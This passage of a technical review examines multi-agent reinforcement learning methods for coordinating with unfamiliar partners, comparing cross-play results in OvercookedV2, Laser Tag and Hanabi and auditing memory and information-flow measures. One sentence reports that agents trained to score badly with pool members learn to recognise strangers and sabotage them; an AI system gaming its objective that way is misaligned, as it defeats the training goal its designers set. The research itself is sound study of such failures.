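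The penalty alone could double the gap, as in the example with eight deliveries. The researchers also couldn't keep the old network, because agents with a similar one failed to learn good policies in the new layouts and had trouble taking the recipe into account even with a full view. Yang and colleagues decided against using OvercookedV2 for their study of limited views because it changes the coordination problem and the evaluation method as well as what the agents see.

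Comparing standard and augmented agents within the new layouts is more informative, because both have the same kitchen, view and penalty. This comparison supports the claim that practice in more situations does little to improve new pairings in most of these layouts. It doesn't show how much of the layouts' difficulty comes from the private recipe and how much from the 25-cell view, because no row of the table has one without the other.

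Cross-play scores for the five original layouts with a limited view would come closest to separating the two, because the recipe would be the same for everyone and Gessler and colleagues had already tested these kitchens with a full view. They trained ten teams on each layout with a view radius of 2 but published only the self-play learning curves. Even with cross-play scores, the comparison would need a full-view baseline that used the same random starting positions and the new network. Tessera and colleagues trained agents on the same kitchens in 2026, but they also reported returns only for agents that trained together.

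## Training methods meant to make agents work with new partners

State augmentation exposes agents to unfamiliar situations, but each agent still trains with a copy of itself. Some other methods train an agent with many different policies so that it can't depend on the behavior of any one, while others try to keep arbitrary conventions from forming. Several of these methods work well in Laser Tag, in the original Overcooked kitchens or in Hanabi. In the OvercookedV2 layouts where a cook has to learn the recipe from a button or an arbitrary signal, their best average score with new partners is 46 points, slightly more than two soups are worth.

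### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues measured the losses in Laser Tag to motivate their own training method, policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a policy trained to do as well as possible with a given mixture of partners. The method builds up a set of policies for each player:

1. Start with a single policy per player, which acts at random.
2. Pair every policy of one player with every policy of the other, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
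3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each player, which assigns a probability to each policy in the player's set.
4. Train a new policy for each player. In every training episode, draw the partner's policy from the partner's mixture and keep it fixed.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and go back to step 2.

The partner's policies don't change during step 4, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whereas independent learners have to adapt to a partner that is also learning.

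The rule for computing the mixture determines what kind of method this is. If all the weight goes to the partner's current, still-learning policy, the result is independent learning. Equal weights on all earlier policies give fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, and weights from an equilibrium of the payoff table give the "double oracle" algorithm. Lanctot and colleagues objected that responses to an equilibrium can overfit to that equilibrium. They therefore gave every policy a minimum probability, so that the learner keeps meeting all of them. In one of their rules, replicator dynamics, the probability x_k of policy k changes at the rate

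dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy],

where A is the player's payoff table and y the partner's mixture. The bracket is the amount by which policy k does better than the player's average.

The method can be worked through by hand on the Climb Game, the payoff table behind the fire game. The best response to a random partner is C for both players, so the first round adds C to both sets. Two C players earn 5, more than any pairing that involves the random policy, so the mixtures shift towards C. Once player 2's mixture gives C a weight of about 0.9, player 1's best response becomes B. But no mixture of random play, B and C makes A the best response for either player, because A loses more against B than it gains from the occasional A in random play. With exact responses, the sets would never include A, and every run would miss the best outcome of 11. The method protects against depending on one partner,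 but the fire game was built to study a different problem.

### Deep cognitive hierarchies in Laser Tag

Training one response after another is slow because each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore ran a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of levels in advance and gives each player one training process per level. Level 0 acts at random. Each higher level trains with a mixture of the partner's policies from its own level or below. The processes regularly save their policies to a shared disk and load each other's, so they train with slightly outdated copies. They also estimate the mixtures from sampled episodes instead of filling in a full payoff table, which would have 10,000 entries for four players with ten policies each.

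The table gives the results for ten levels, next to the losses of independent learners:

| Map | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Loss, independent learners | Loss, ten levels | Reduction in percentage points | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 0.342 | 0.055 | 28.7 | 84% |
| small3, as printed | 27.00 | 23.45 | 0.625 | 0.082 | 54.3 | 87% |
| small3, from the means | 27.00 | 23.45 | 0.607 | 0.131 | 47.6 | 78% |
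| small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 0.717 | 0.150 | 56.7 | 79% |

Lanctot and colleagues report reductions of 28.7%, 54.3% and 56.7% and write that the reduction grows with map size. It grows in percentage points because independent learners lose more on larger maps, so there is more loss to remove. As a share of the independent learners' loss, the reduction is about four fifths on every map and slightly lower on small4 than on small2.

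The improvement comes mainly from better play with new partners. Cross-play scores rose from 20.03 to 26.63 on small2, from 9.06 to 23.45 on small3 and from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4. Self-play scores fell by about 7% on small2 and small4, and rose by 17% on small3. A ten-level hierarchy for two players trains 20 policies, while a pair of independent learners trains two, so some of the gain may come from more training.

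In the two games that had no notable loss to begin with, the method only lowered the cross-play score, from 146.89 to 138.74 in Gathering and from 106.32 to 91.49 in Pathfind. An agent that already collects apples equally well with any partner gains nothing from training with more partners.

On small4, three levels were enough to lower the loss to 0.246, and five levels lowered it to 0.156. Doubling the number to ten gained only another 0.006. (For three levels, the paper prints a reduction of 44%, but 0.717 − 0.246 is 47.1 points.)

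At test time, the agents played the whole mixture from the top level. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the highest-level policy alone and got losses of 0.147, 0.27 and 0.118 on the three maps. They conclude that the mixture is important during play. The results on small2 and small3 fit that conclusion, but on small4 the single policy had a smaller loss than the mixture.

### Fictitious co-play

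Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, also trains a response to a set of policies, but the set is fixed before that training begins. Researchers first train several self-play teams from different seeds and keep copies from earlier stages of training along with the final versions. They then train a new agent with partners from this pool. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners, as Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) explain in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*.

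The method works well when agents can see everything. When Kang and colleagues used it to train agents in the original kitchens, the cross-play score rose from 32 to 107 in Counter Circuit, from 41 to 166 in Coordination Ring and from 10 to 140 in Forced Coordination. In all three kitchens, the method's self-play score was slightly lower than its cross-play score. These agents never trained with copies of themselves, so a copy is as new to them as any other unfamiliar partner.

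When the recipe is private, the training pool itself can prevent coordination, because an agent trained with it can learn to use only the signals that some partner in the pool sends or understands. Suppose half of the pool's informed agents use one onion code and half use the opposite code. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, a cook that trains with both groups has no way to find out which code its partner uses. Pressing the button would show the cook the recipe, but informed agents that already have a code have no reason to press it. A new informed agent training with the pool's cooks could press the button, but those cooks may never have learned to read it.

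A more varied pool would at least contain both codes. One way to build such a pool is to train each new member to score well with itself and badly with the existing members. Such agents tend to cheat by recognising strangers and sabotaging them. To address this, Loo and colleagues use a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue, to simulate self-play from situations that arose between mismatched agents. An agent then can't tell from the situation that it is playing with a stranger. They tested the method in fully and partially observable versions of Overcooked and report that the amount of play it needs grows only linearly with pool size.

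### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 to stop agents from choosing arbitrarily between equivalent options. The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of renaming its actions, observations and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In every training episode, each agent gets its own random renaming φ. The objective is

J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ],

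the expected return over all pairs of renamings.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a three-action game. The team earns 2 if both agents choose the first action or both choose the second, and loses 2 if one chooses each. If either agent chooses the third action, the team earns 1. Self-play teams settle on the first or second action and earn 2, but across many runs their cross-play score averages 0. Other-play scrambles the names of the first two actions separately for each agent, so a plan for both to choose the first action also averages 0. The best choice is then the third action, which earns 1 with any partner.

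For OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues scrambled the names of the recipe ingredients. An agent might see every onion as broccoli and every broccoli as an onion, including those on the recipe indicator. This rules out a code such as "stand on the left for onion soup", because the informed agent could stand on the left for either soup, depending on whether its names are swapped. Two other codes still work. If the informed agent puts down whatever ingredient it sees on the indicator, the real ingredient on the counter matches the real recipe, whether or not the names are swapped. If it always puts down the other ingredient, the real ingredient never matches the recipe. The two codes are equally good under the other-play objective, but they are incompatible.

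Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) describe the same limitation in *Expected Return Symmetries*, using a game in which two agents choose levers over two rounds and score when they match. With three levers, other-play finds a good strategy. Agents that matched in the first round repeat their choice, and agents that did not both move to the lever neither has tried. With two levers, a mismatch leaves no untried lever. "Repeat" and "switch" are equally good conventions in this version, and no renaming of the levers turns one into the other.

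### Both methods on OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues tested ten agents per method on each of their six layouts:

| Layout | Plain self-play training: cross-play score | State augmentation: cross-play score | Other-play: self-play / cross-play | Fictitious co-play: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
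| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Other-play did better with new partners than plain self-play on all six layouts, but in the first four it mostly turned large losses into scores near zero. Its agents earned 121 points or more with their own partners in those layouts, far more than a cook could earn by guessing, so they must have passed on the recipe somehow. In the Grounded Coordination layouts they can't have relied mainly on the button, because a new partner trained the same way would have understood it. The two ingredient codes that survive the renaming are a likely explanation, but they can't be the only one. If every agent in Grounded Coordination Simple used one of two opposite codes, the cross-play scores would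 cluster around 122 and −122, with a standard deviation of about 120. The published standard deviation is 73, so many pairings must have scored between those two values.

Fictitious co-play has the highest cross-play score in the first four layouts and the lowest in the other two. Gessler and colleagues note that their pool was small and that a larger one might help. The cross-play scores could also overstate what the method achieves if the ten agents trained with the same pool, because they may all have learned its most common code.

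State augmentation is clearly ahead only in Demo Cook Simple, the layout where extra practice closed most of the gap.

### Learned symmetries

Other-play requires someone to list the symmetries of each layout. Muglich and colleagues instead learn which changes of actions and observations turn one good policy into another that is equally good. They call these changes expected return symmetries. These include every true symmetry of the game and usually others.

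For each of the five agents tested on OvercookedV2, the researchers trained 12 policies in self-play, took pairs of them, and searched for a transformation φ that maximised the cross-play score between πᵢ and φ(πⱼ). In principle, such a transformation can turn one onion code into its opposite, which renaming the ingredients can't do. The researchers kept 16 transformations, used them in place of known symmetries to train three policies with other-play, and tested the best one.

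In Grounded Coordination Simple, the agents scored 15.8 with new partners, compared with 6.74 for agents trained with plain self-play. The gain of 9 points is less than half the value of a soup, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. This is roughly what we would expect if the agents had stopped using their codes without learning to use the button reliably.

The gain could also be due to chance. Muglich and colleagues report that pairs of self-play agents were either highly compatible or incompatible. If compatible pairs earned 162 points and incompatible pairs lost 162, a three-to-two split of five runs would average −32 points, and a four-to-one split would average 32. One run settling on the other code would then change the baseline by about 65 points.

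In two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the same method raised the cross-play score from 4.02 to 21.64 and lowered the self-play score only from 24.04 to 23.74. Other-play reached 8.61 in cross-play, even though its agents were given all 120 ways to rename the five colours. Hanabi hides much information from each player, so hidden information alone does not explain why the method helped so little in the kitchen.

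### Rewarding randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change, a larger entropy bonus, can prevent incompatible conventions. Many learning algorithms, including PPO, add this bonus as a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. The researchers proved that if the bonus is large enough, learning ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and this policy treats equivalent options alike. The proof assumes a table of action probabilities and exact gradients, which neural networks trained on samples don't have. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by having the agents always take the most likely action.

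In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely changed the self-play score. The new cross-play score was higher than those of several methods designed specifically for new partners.

The approach fails when a good strategy depends on a precise response from the partner. Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game that resembles the Grounded Coordination layouts. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send one of two arbitrary signals without losing points, give up points to show Bob the animal, or take a safe reward of 1. Bob then earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or takes the safe reward himself. When Alice loses 3 points for showing the animal, a large bonus leads her to show it in every run, which earns a total of 7 with any partner. When she loses 8, showing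 the animal would still earn 2 points, more than the safe reward. But a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob's guesses so unreliable during training that Alice learns to take the safe reward.

### Joint-attention other-play

The newest of these methods, from October 2026, adds a signal to other-play that agents can use to coordinate. Benintendi and colleagues argue that removing arbitrary conventions isn't enough when several options remain equally good. Their signal is similar to the one two people have when they are asked to pick the same card and can watch where the other is looking.

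Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight the network places on each part of the agent's view. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's previous map as input. An extra term in the training objective pushes the agent's attention towards the objects that its partner will attend to next. Computing this term requires a detector that marks the relevant objects, but only during training.

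Benintendi and colleagues first tried the method in a game where two agents must privately pick the same one of five cards after seven steps of deliberation. Over 48 runs, the agents succeeded 87.2% of the time with their own partners and 82.3% of the time with new ones. Plain self-play agents always succeeded with their own partners but did no better than chance with new ones, and other-play agents did no better than chance with either. The method also dropped to chance with new partners when the researchers removed any one of its three parts: the renaming, the partner's map or the extra training term. The drop was unavoidable when they removed the partner's map, because an agent then has no way to know which card a new partner has in mind, and no training method could succeed more than one time in five.

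The second test was a foraging game on a fully visible 12-by-12 grid, where both agents must lift each of eight apples together within 50 steps. The method scored 0.446 with new partners, compared with 0.229 for plain self-play.

On OvercookedV2, the researchers tested one layout, Demo Cook Simple, with 12 runs per method:

| Method | Cross-play score ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
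| Other-play | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| Large entropy bonus, best setting | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| Joint-attention other-play | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

The ranking is plausible, but the differences are small. Joint attention scored 15 points more than other-play, which is less than the value of one soup, and 7 points more than the large entropy bonus, which is about half the standard error of the entropy bonus score. But joint attention's results vary much less between pairings than those of the other methods. Its agents scored 143.3 in self-play and lost only 8% of that with new partners.

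Joint-attention agents also have an advantage over the others because they receive an attention map from inside their partner's network. In OvercookedV2, an agent receives only the part of the map that covers its own view, so the map does not directly reveal the recipe. But the map is still an extra channel between the agents, and the method works only with partners that can supply one. A human partner would need an eye tracker or something similar.

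### Comparing scores between papers

Other-play scored 47 with new partners on Demo Cook Simple in Gessler and colleagues' experiments and 116.8 in Benintendi and colleagues'. Both groups trained for 30 million steps on the same layout, and their plain self-play agents earned similar amounts with their own partners, so the scores seem to be on the same scale. The main difference between the studies is how the program presents an agent's view, which also raised plain self-play's score with new partners from 36 to 104.2. Other-play gained 11 points over plain self-play in the first study and 13 in the second, so the results for the method agree quite well even though its scores are 70 points apart.

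The same check is less reassuring for Grounded Coordination Simple. Plain self-play scored −55 with new partners in one paper and 6.74 in another, although its self-play scores were similar (154 and 162). That 62-point gap between papers is almost seven times the gain from learned symmetries, so ranking learned symmetries, which scored 15.8, above other-play, which scored 4, would be a mistake.

The margins of error also differ, because Gessler and colleagues give standard deviations, which measure the spread of the scores, while Benintendi and colleagues give standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the mean. So the first paper's 47 ± 48 appears in the second as 47 ± 15.2, where 15.2 is 48 divided by the square root of ten.

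### Small gaps and poor results

The cross-play gap can't serve as a measure of success on its own, because any method that makes agents less effective can also shrink the gap. For example, an agent that stands in a corner for the whole episode has no gap, since it earns 0 with its own partner and with everyone else.

A method can have a small gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when its agents do poorly with new partners. In Demo Cook Simple, fictitious co-play had the smallest gap of the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tested there (25 points), but also the lowest cross-play score (1 point). State augmentation had a gap of 54 points, but its agents scored 112 points with new partners. In Grounded Coordination Simple, learned symmetries reduced the gap from 156 points to 12, almost entirely by lowering the self-play score.

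In the fully visible kitchens, too, a method with a smaller gap can score lower with new partners. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on Counter Circuit, maximum entropy population-based training, which trains with a deliberately varied population, had a gap of 4 points and scored 83 with new partners. Their own method had a gap of 78 but scored 168. In Asymmetric Advantages, a third method had a gap of 0 and a score of 240, while plain self-play agents scored about 500 with any partner.

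A lower self-play score isn't always a bad sign, however. In the guessing game with Alice and Bob, agents that give up 3 points to show the animal score 7 with their own partners, instead of the 10 they could get with an arbitrary code. But they also score 7 with strangers, where opposite codes would have lost them 10. The cross-play score distinguishes this trade from the one in Grounded Coordination Simple, where agents gave up 134 points with their own partners and gained 9 with new ones.

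### What helps when the partner has the missing information

Agents can handle hidden information more easily with a new partner when they can work it out from the rules of the game. The partner's position is the easiest case. Yang and colleagues trained agents for kitchens where the partner often walks out of view. Separate networks estimate where the partner is and what it will do next. The researchers train these networks on the partner's recorded position and actions, but at test time the agent has only its own observations. The rules limit where the partner can be, since a partner last seen three steps ago can't be more than three cells away.

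Yang and colleagues tested the agents with 12 unfamiliar partners on four layouts. On the open layout, their method scored 249.0, compared with 141.6 for fictitious co-play and 101.0 for learned symmetries. On the ring, it scored 125.8, while the other two scored 48.3 and 48.9. On the layout labelled FC, it led by less than two points, well within the margin of error.

In the Demo Cook layouts, the recipe is hidden, but a sensible partner reveals it by cooking. State augmentation, a large entropy bonus and joint attention have each produced cross-play scores above 110 on the simple version. No published method has scored above 62 on the wide version, though Benintendi and colleagues have not tested theirs there.

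Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well on the Grounded Coordination layouts but did not test it. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy, such as a random one, had chosen them. An onion that a random partner left on the counter gives no information about the recipe, but the display after a button press is reliable no matter who pressed the button. The agent should therefore learn to rely on the button. However, Muglich and colleagues count OvercookedV2 among the games where the method is difficult to apply, and note that its agents act simultaneously. More tests on these layouts would help, but researchers still try many new methods on the original kitchens, as Zhang and colleagues did in November 2026.

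Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to struggle in the Test-Time layouts, which have no button. Fictitious co-play comes closest to training agents for these layouts. Its pool can contain partners with opposite codes, and a cook that remembers which deliveries succeeded can work out which code its partner uses. The agents in the experiment averaged 6 points on the simple layout and 23 on the wide one, far below the 140 that an ideal pair would average over eight deliveries.

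## Checking whether a game requires memory and attention to a partner

Playing well with an unfamiliar partner often requires watching what it does and remembering it. Agents learn to do this only if it earns them more reward in training, and a high score with familiar partners does not show that watching and remembering helped. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* with a game that seems to be only about paying attention to partners.

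### The Prediction Game

Four agents play the Prediction Game. At every step, each agent picks one of four actions and also predicts which action each of the other three will pick. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did in the previous step. All four agents share a reward that depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Tessera and colleagues used independent PPO to train four kinds of team, which differed in whether their agents had memory and whether they had observations. The agents without observations received no information, not even the time step, which the blind agents in the StarCraft experiments had.

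| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score after fixed agents replace two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams scored about 90% as much as the best sighted team. An agent doesn't need to see its partners if they always act the same way. Each agent can settle on a pattern of actions, and the others can learn to predict it from the reward alone. The sighted agents also stuck to particular patterns, and their actions depended only weakly on what they saw or remembered.

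The researchers then replaced two agents in each trained team with fixed ones that cycle through the actions. At step t, fixed agent i plays

(i + ⌊t/k⌋ + φ) mod 4,

where k is the number of steps for which it repeats an action and φ is a random shift, drawn anew for each episode. With k = 3 and φ = 1, agent 0 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

All four kinds of agent now scored between 4 and 5. That is roughly what they would get if they still predicted the other trained agent correctly and guessed the rest, because they would then be right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the time. The sighted agents did no better than the blind ones, even though they could see what a fixed neighbour had just done.

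Finally, the researchers trained new agents from scratch alongside two of these fixed partners. If a partner repeats each action three times, a memoryless agent can predict that the last action will be repeated and be right in two steps out of three. An agent with memory can count the steps and also predict the changes. A blind agent can't know where the cycle started. Accordingly, agents with memory learned to predict well, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The sighted agents' actions also depended much more than before on what they saw and remembered.

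Tessera and colleagues conclude that the networks were capable of attending to their partners all along, and they blame games that let agents succeed without doing so. But the rules and the agents' view were the same in both experiments, and only the training partners changed. Similarly, Bob learned to read every bulb in the Button Game when he trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. Whether a game requires attention to a partner therefore depends on the partners as well as the game.

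### Six measures of what trained agents use

In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues checked 37 scenarios from well-known benchmarks more systematically. They trained agents with independent PPO and with MAPPO, which during training also gives the agents a shared estimate of future returns based on every agent's information. They used networks with and without memory for each method, and trained each combination ten times.

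Five of the six measures are based on entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X. For an agent that turns left or right with equal probability, it is 1 bit. The mutual information

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. I(X; Y | Z) is the further reduction that Y brings when Z is already known.

Suppose a robot sees a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green. The lamp goes out, and a step later the robot turns left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. The robot's current view doesn't help predict which way it will turn, so the mutual information between view and action is 0, and the full 1 bit of information about the turn is in its memory.

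In the list below, Oᵢ is agent i's current observation, Aᵢ is its action, and hᵢ is its history, including the current observation. Mᵢ is its record of earlier steps, which is the internal state for a network with memory, or a window of recent observations for a memoryless one.

- The memory advantage is J(π with memory) − J(π without memory), the difference in return between two teams trained in the same way.
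- Use of history is I(Mᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), or how much the past helps to predict an agent's action when its current view is known.
- Use of the current view is I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ).
- Private information flow from agent i to agent j is I(hᵢ; Aⱼ | hⱼ), or how much agent i's history helps to predict agent j's action beyond what agent j's own history reveals.
- Same-step coupling is I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), or how closely two simultaneous actions are related beyond what the current views explain.
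- Influence over time is the average over all steps of I(hᵢ⁻; Aⱼ | hⱼ⁻), where the minus sign means that the history stops at the previous step. It captures how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action.

The researchers divide each mutual information by the uncertainty about the action that it could have removed, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when two things are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but breaks the link between its actions and what it saw, what it remembered and what its partner did. A property counts as present if the original value is higher than the average for the shuffled data for at least one agent under at least one training method.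 For memory to count as helpful, the memory advantage must also be statistically significant.

### What the audit found in the kitchens

The table shows how many scenarios in each group passed each test.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
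| StarCraft-style battles, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robots with one agent per body part | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents' use of history was above the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory helped in only 16. Agents can thus keep track of the past without gaining anything from it. Only the Multi-Particle Environments, a set of simple games in continuous space, passed all four tests in every scenario.

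The lack of a memory advantage is unsurprising in the fully visible original kitchens, but more surprising in OvercookedV2, with its private recipes. These are the median differences in return per layout:

| Layout | Memory advantage, Overcooked | Memory advantage, OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0 | −26 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | −220 | −20 |
| Coordination Ring | −40 | +31 |
| Forced Coordination | 0 | −6 |
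| Counter Circuit | −36 | −9 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | – | −3 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | – | −17 |
| Test-Time Simple | – | −3 |
| Test-Time Wide | – | +1 |
| Demo Cook Simple | – | −61 |
| Demo Cook Wide | – | −11 |

A game can hide information from a partner without rewarding memory because the kitchen can store the information. If the informed agent leaves an onion on the counter, a memoryless cook can read the signal whenever it passes. Once the cook is holding an onion, it can see what it was doing, and once the onion is in the pot, it can see which soup it has started. Memory would matter more if the signal disappeared before the cook could act on it.

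Poor training may also hide a real advantage of memory. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the whole kitchen is visible, agents with memory scored 220 points (11 soups) less than agents without it. Memory can't lower the best possible score, since an agent can always ignore it. The loss must therefore come from training, where networks with memory are often harder to optimise. If the same difficulty lowers scores in OvercookedV2, it could cancel out a benefit that better-trained agents would show.

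A difference near zero could also mean either that both kinds of agent played well or that both played badly. Gessler and colleagues' memoryless agents failed to learn these layouts, but their new network had extra layers as well as memory. The audit therefore doesn't contradict their results, and it raises the possibility that the improvement came from the extra layers.

### What the private-information result can show

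Tessera and colleagues see the increase from one of five kitchens to nine of 11 as evidence that the measure works, because the designers of OvercookedV2 added private information on purpose. The highest value per layout also rises, from between 0.03 and 0.08 in the original kitchens to between 0.10 and 0.12 in the six new ones.

The comparison slightly favours OvercookedV2, because each of its layouts could pass under any of four training setups, compared with two for each original layout. The researchers left out MAPPO where all agents see everything. The audit also detected no private information flow in Hanabi, which is a problem for the measure because players can't see their own cards.

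A more basic difficulty is that, by definition, the exact private information flow is always zero for agents that act separately. In a Dec-POMDP, agent j chooses its action from a policy πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ), so once its own history hⱼ is known, nothing that agent i has seen can improve the prediction of that action. This holds even if one agent constantly signals to the other, because the signals received are part of the receiver's own history.

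The positive values must then come from the estimates, which rely on limited samples and can't fully account for an agent's history. When the informed agent sees "onion soup" and the cook reads its signal correctly, the recipe and the cook's actions are related. An estimator that accounts for only part of the cook's history will attribute some of this relationship to the informed agent.

The memoryless agents provide a check on the estimates because their actions depend only on the current view, so their use of history should be exactly zero. In the original kitchens, the estimates for these agents were between 0.10 and 0.17, and in four of the five layouts they were higher than for agents with memory. The shuffled baseline doesn't rule out this error. Shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own view, so a value above the baseline may reflect only that link. A stricter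 baseline would swap the partner's histories between moments when the agent's own history was similar.

The contrast between the two versions of Overcooked may indicate that what one cook knows is more closely related to what the other does in OvercookedV2. But it doesn't show that the informed cook knows something its partner doesn't when the partner acts. The evidence for that comes from the design of the layouts.

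The researchers warn that all six measures describe policies learned by two particular algorithms, so a stronger algorithm could give different results for the same game. They also caution that borderline values are unreliable and that the measures capture statistical dependence, not cause. For influence over time, suppose one cook sees that a soup is ready, and a step later the other cook sees it too and goes to fetch a dish. The first cook's past helps predict the second cook's move, although the first cook did not cause it.

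The researchers also tested whether the measures predict how agents behave. They added random noise to the observations in two of the Multi-Particle games. Scores fell further in the game where agents made more use of their current view. This is weak evidence that the measures predict behavior, because the comparison covers only two games.

### Memory becomes useful when partners vary

In the audit, every agent played with its training partners. These partners are predictable, which may be another reason memory made no difference in the kitchens. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent with varied partners in Overcooked and got a different result (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*).

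In the main experiment, each partner can fill the pot or serve soup, and it is faster at one job than the other because it waits fewer steps between actions. The learning agent has an extra action that tells the partner which job to do. The agent does best if it finds out which job the partner is faster at, but the current state of the kitchen doesn't show this, so the agent has to remember how the partner has performed.

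Across five layouts, agents with memory that had trained with varied partners scored higher than both memoryless agents and agents with memory that had trained with only one partner. They also more consistently gave each partner the job that partner did faster. When a partner's strengths reversed halfway through an episode, the rate of soup production recovered.

The researchers then tried to read each partner's speed from the agent's internal state with a linear probe, a simple classifier. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The probe did much worse on an agent that had trained without being able to choose its partner's job. It did worse even than on an agent trained with only one partner, although the agent without a choice had met the full range of partners. An agent therefore needed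 both varied partners and a way to use what it learned about them in order to keep a detailed record of their abilities.

In another experiment, the agent could see only its own cell, its direction and what it was holding. Its partners prepared onions and varied in competence, with some acting at random 5% of the time and others 95%. Agents that had memory and trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

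The low score of the memoryless agents is weak evidence that the game requires attention to a partner, because an agent that sees so little also needs memory to keep track of its own work. The comparison between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, since both groups had memory. But varied partners also lead to more varied situations in the kitchen, which may explain part of the difference. The probe results are better evidence that agents remember something about the partner itself.

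### Looking for disagreement between agents

The measures in the audit need data from many completed episodes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a less demanding check that flags likely failures before an episode begins. It compares the value estimates of agents trained with Q-learning. Agents that share a reward should estimate about the same return from the same situation, so a large difference may indicate a problem.

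For a state s, the method adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|, summed over all pairs i < j.

Each maximum is over the agent's own actions, so it is the return the agent expects if it acts as well as it can. The tester measures D at the start of 25 episodes and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of those values. The tester then generates new starting states and runs an episode only if D exceeds the threshold. Deciding whether to run an episode requires one calculation per agent and no simulation.

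Gross and colleagues combined the method with two ways of generating starting states: random sampling and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the states that led to the lowest scores. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell within roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing. The table shows the share of each method's episodes that failed, for policies trained with separate networks or with one network shared by all agents.

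| Game and networks | Random | Random with value check | Genetic | Genetic with value check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Simple Spread with two agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
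| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the Multi-Particle Environments, the method worked well in Speaker Listener, where one agent has to tell the other which landmark to go to, and in most versions of Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks. The results were much weaker in the two gridworlds. In Coin Collector, the check made failures more common only with a shared network, and the average reward also rose. The selected starting states led to more very good episodes as well as more very bad ones. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the check made no useful difference.

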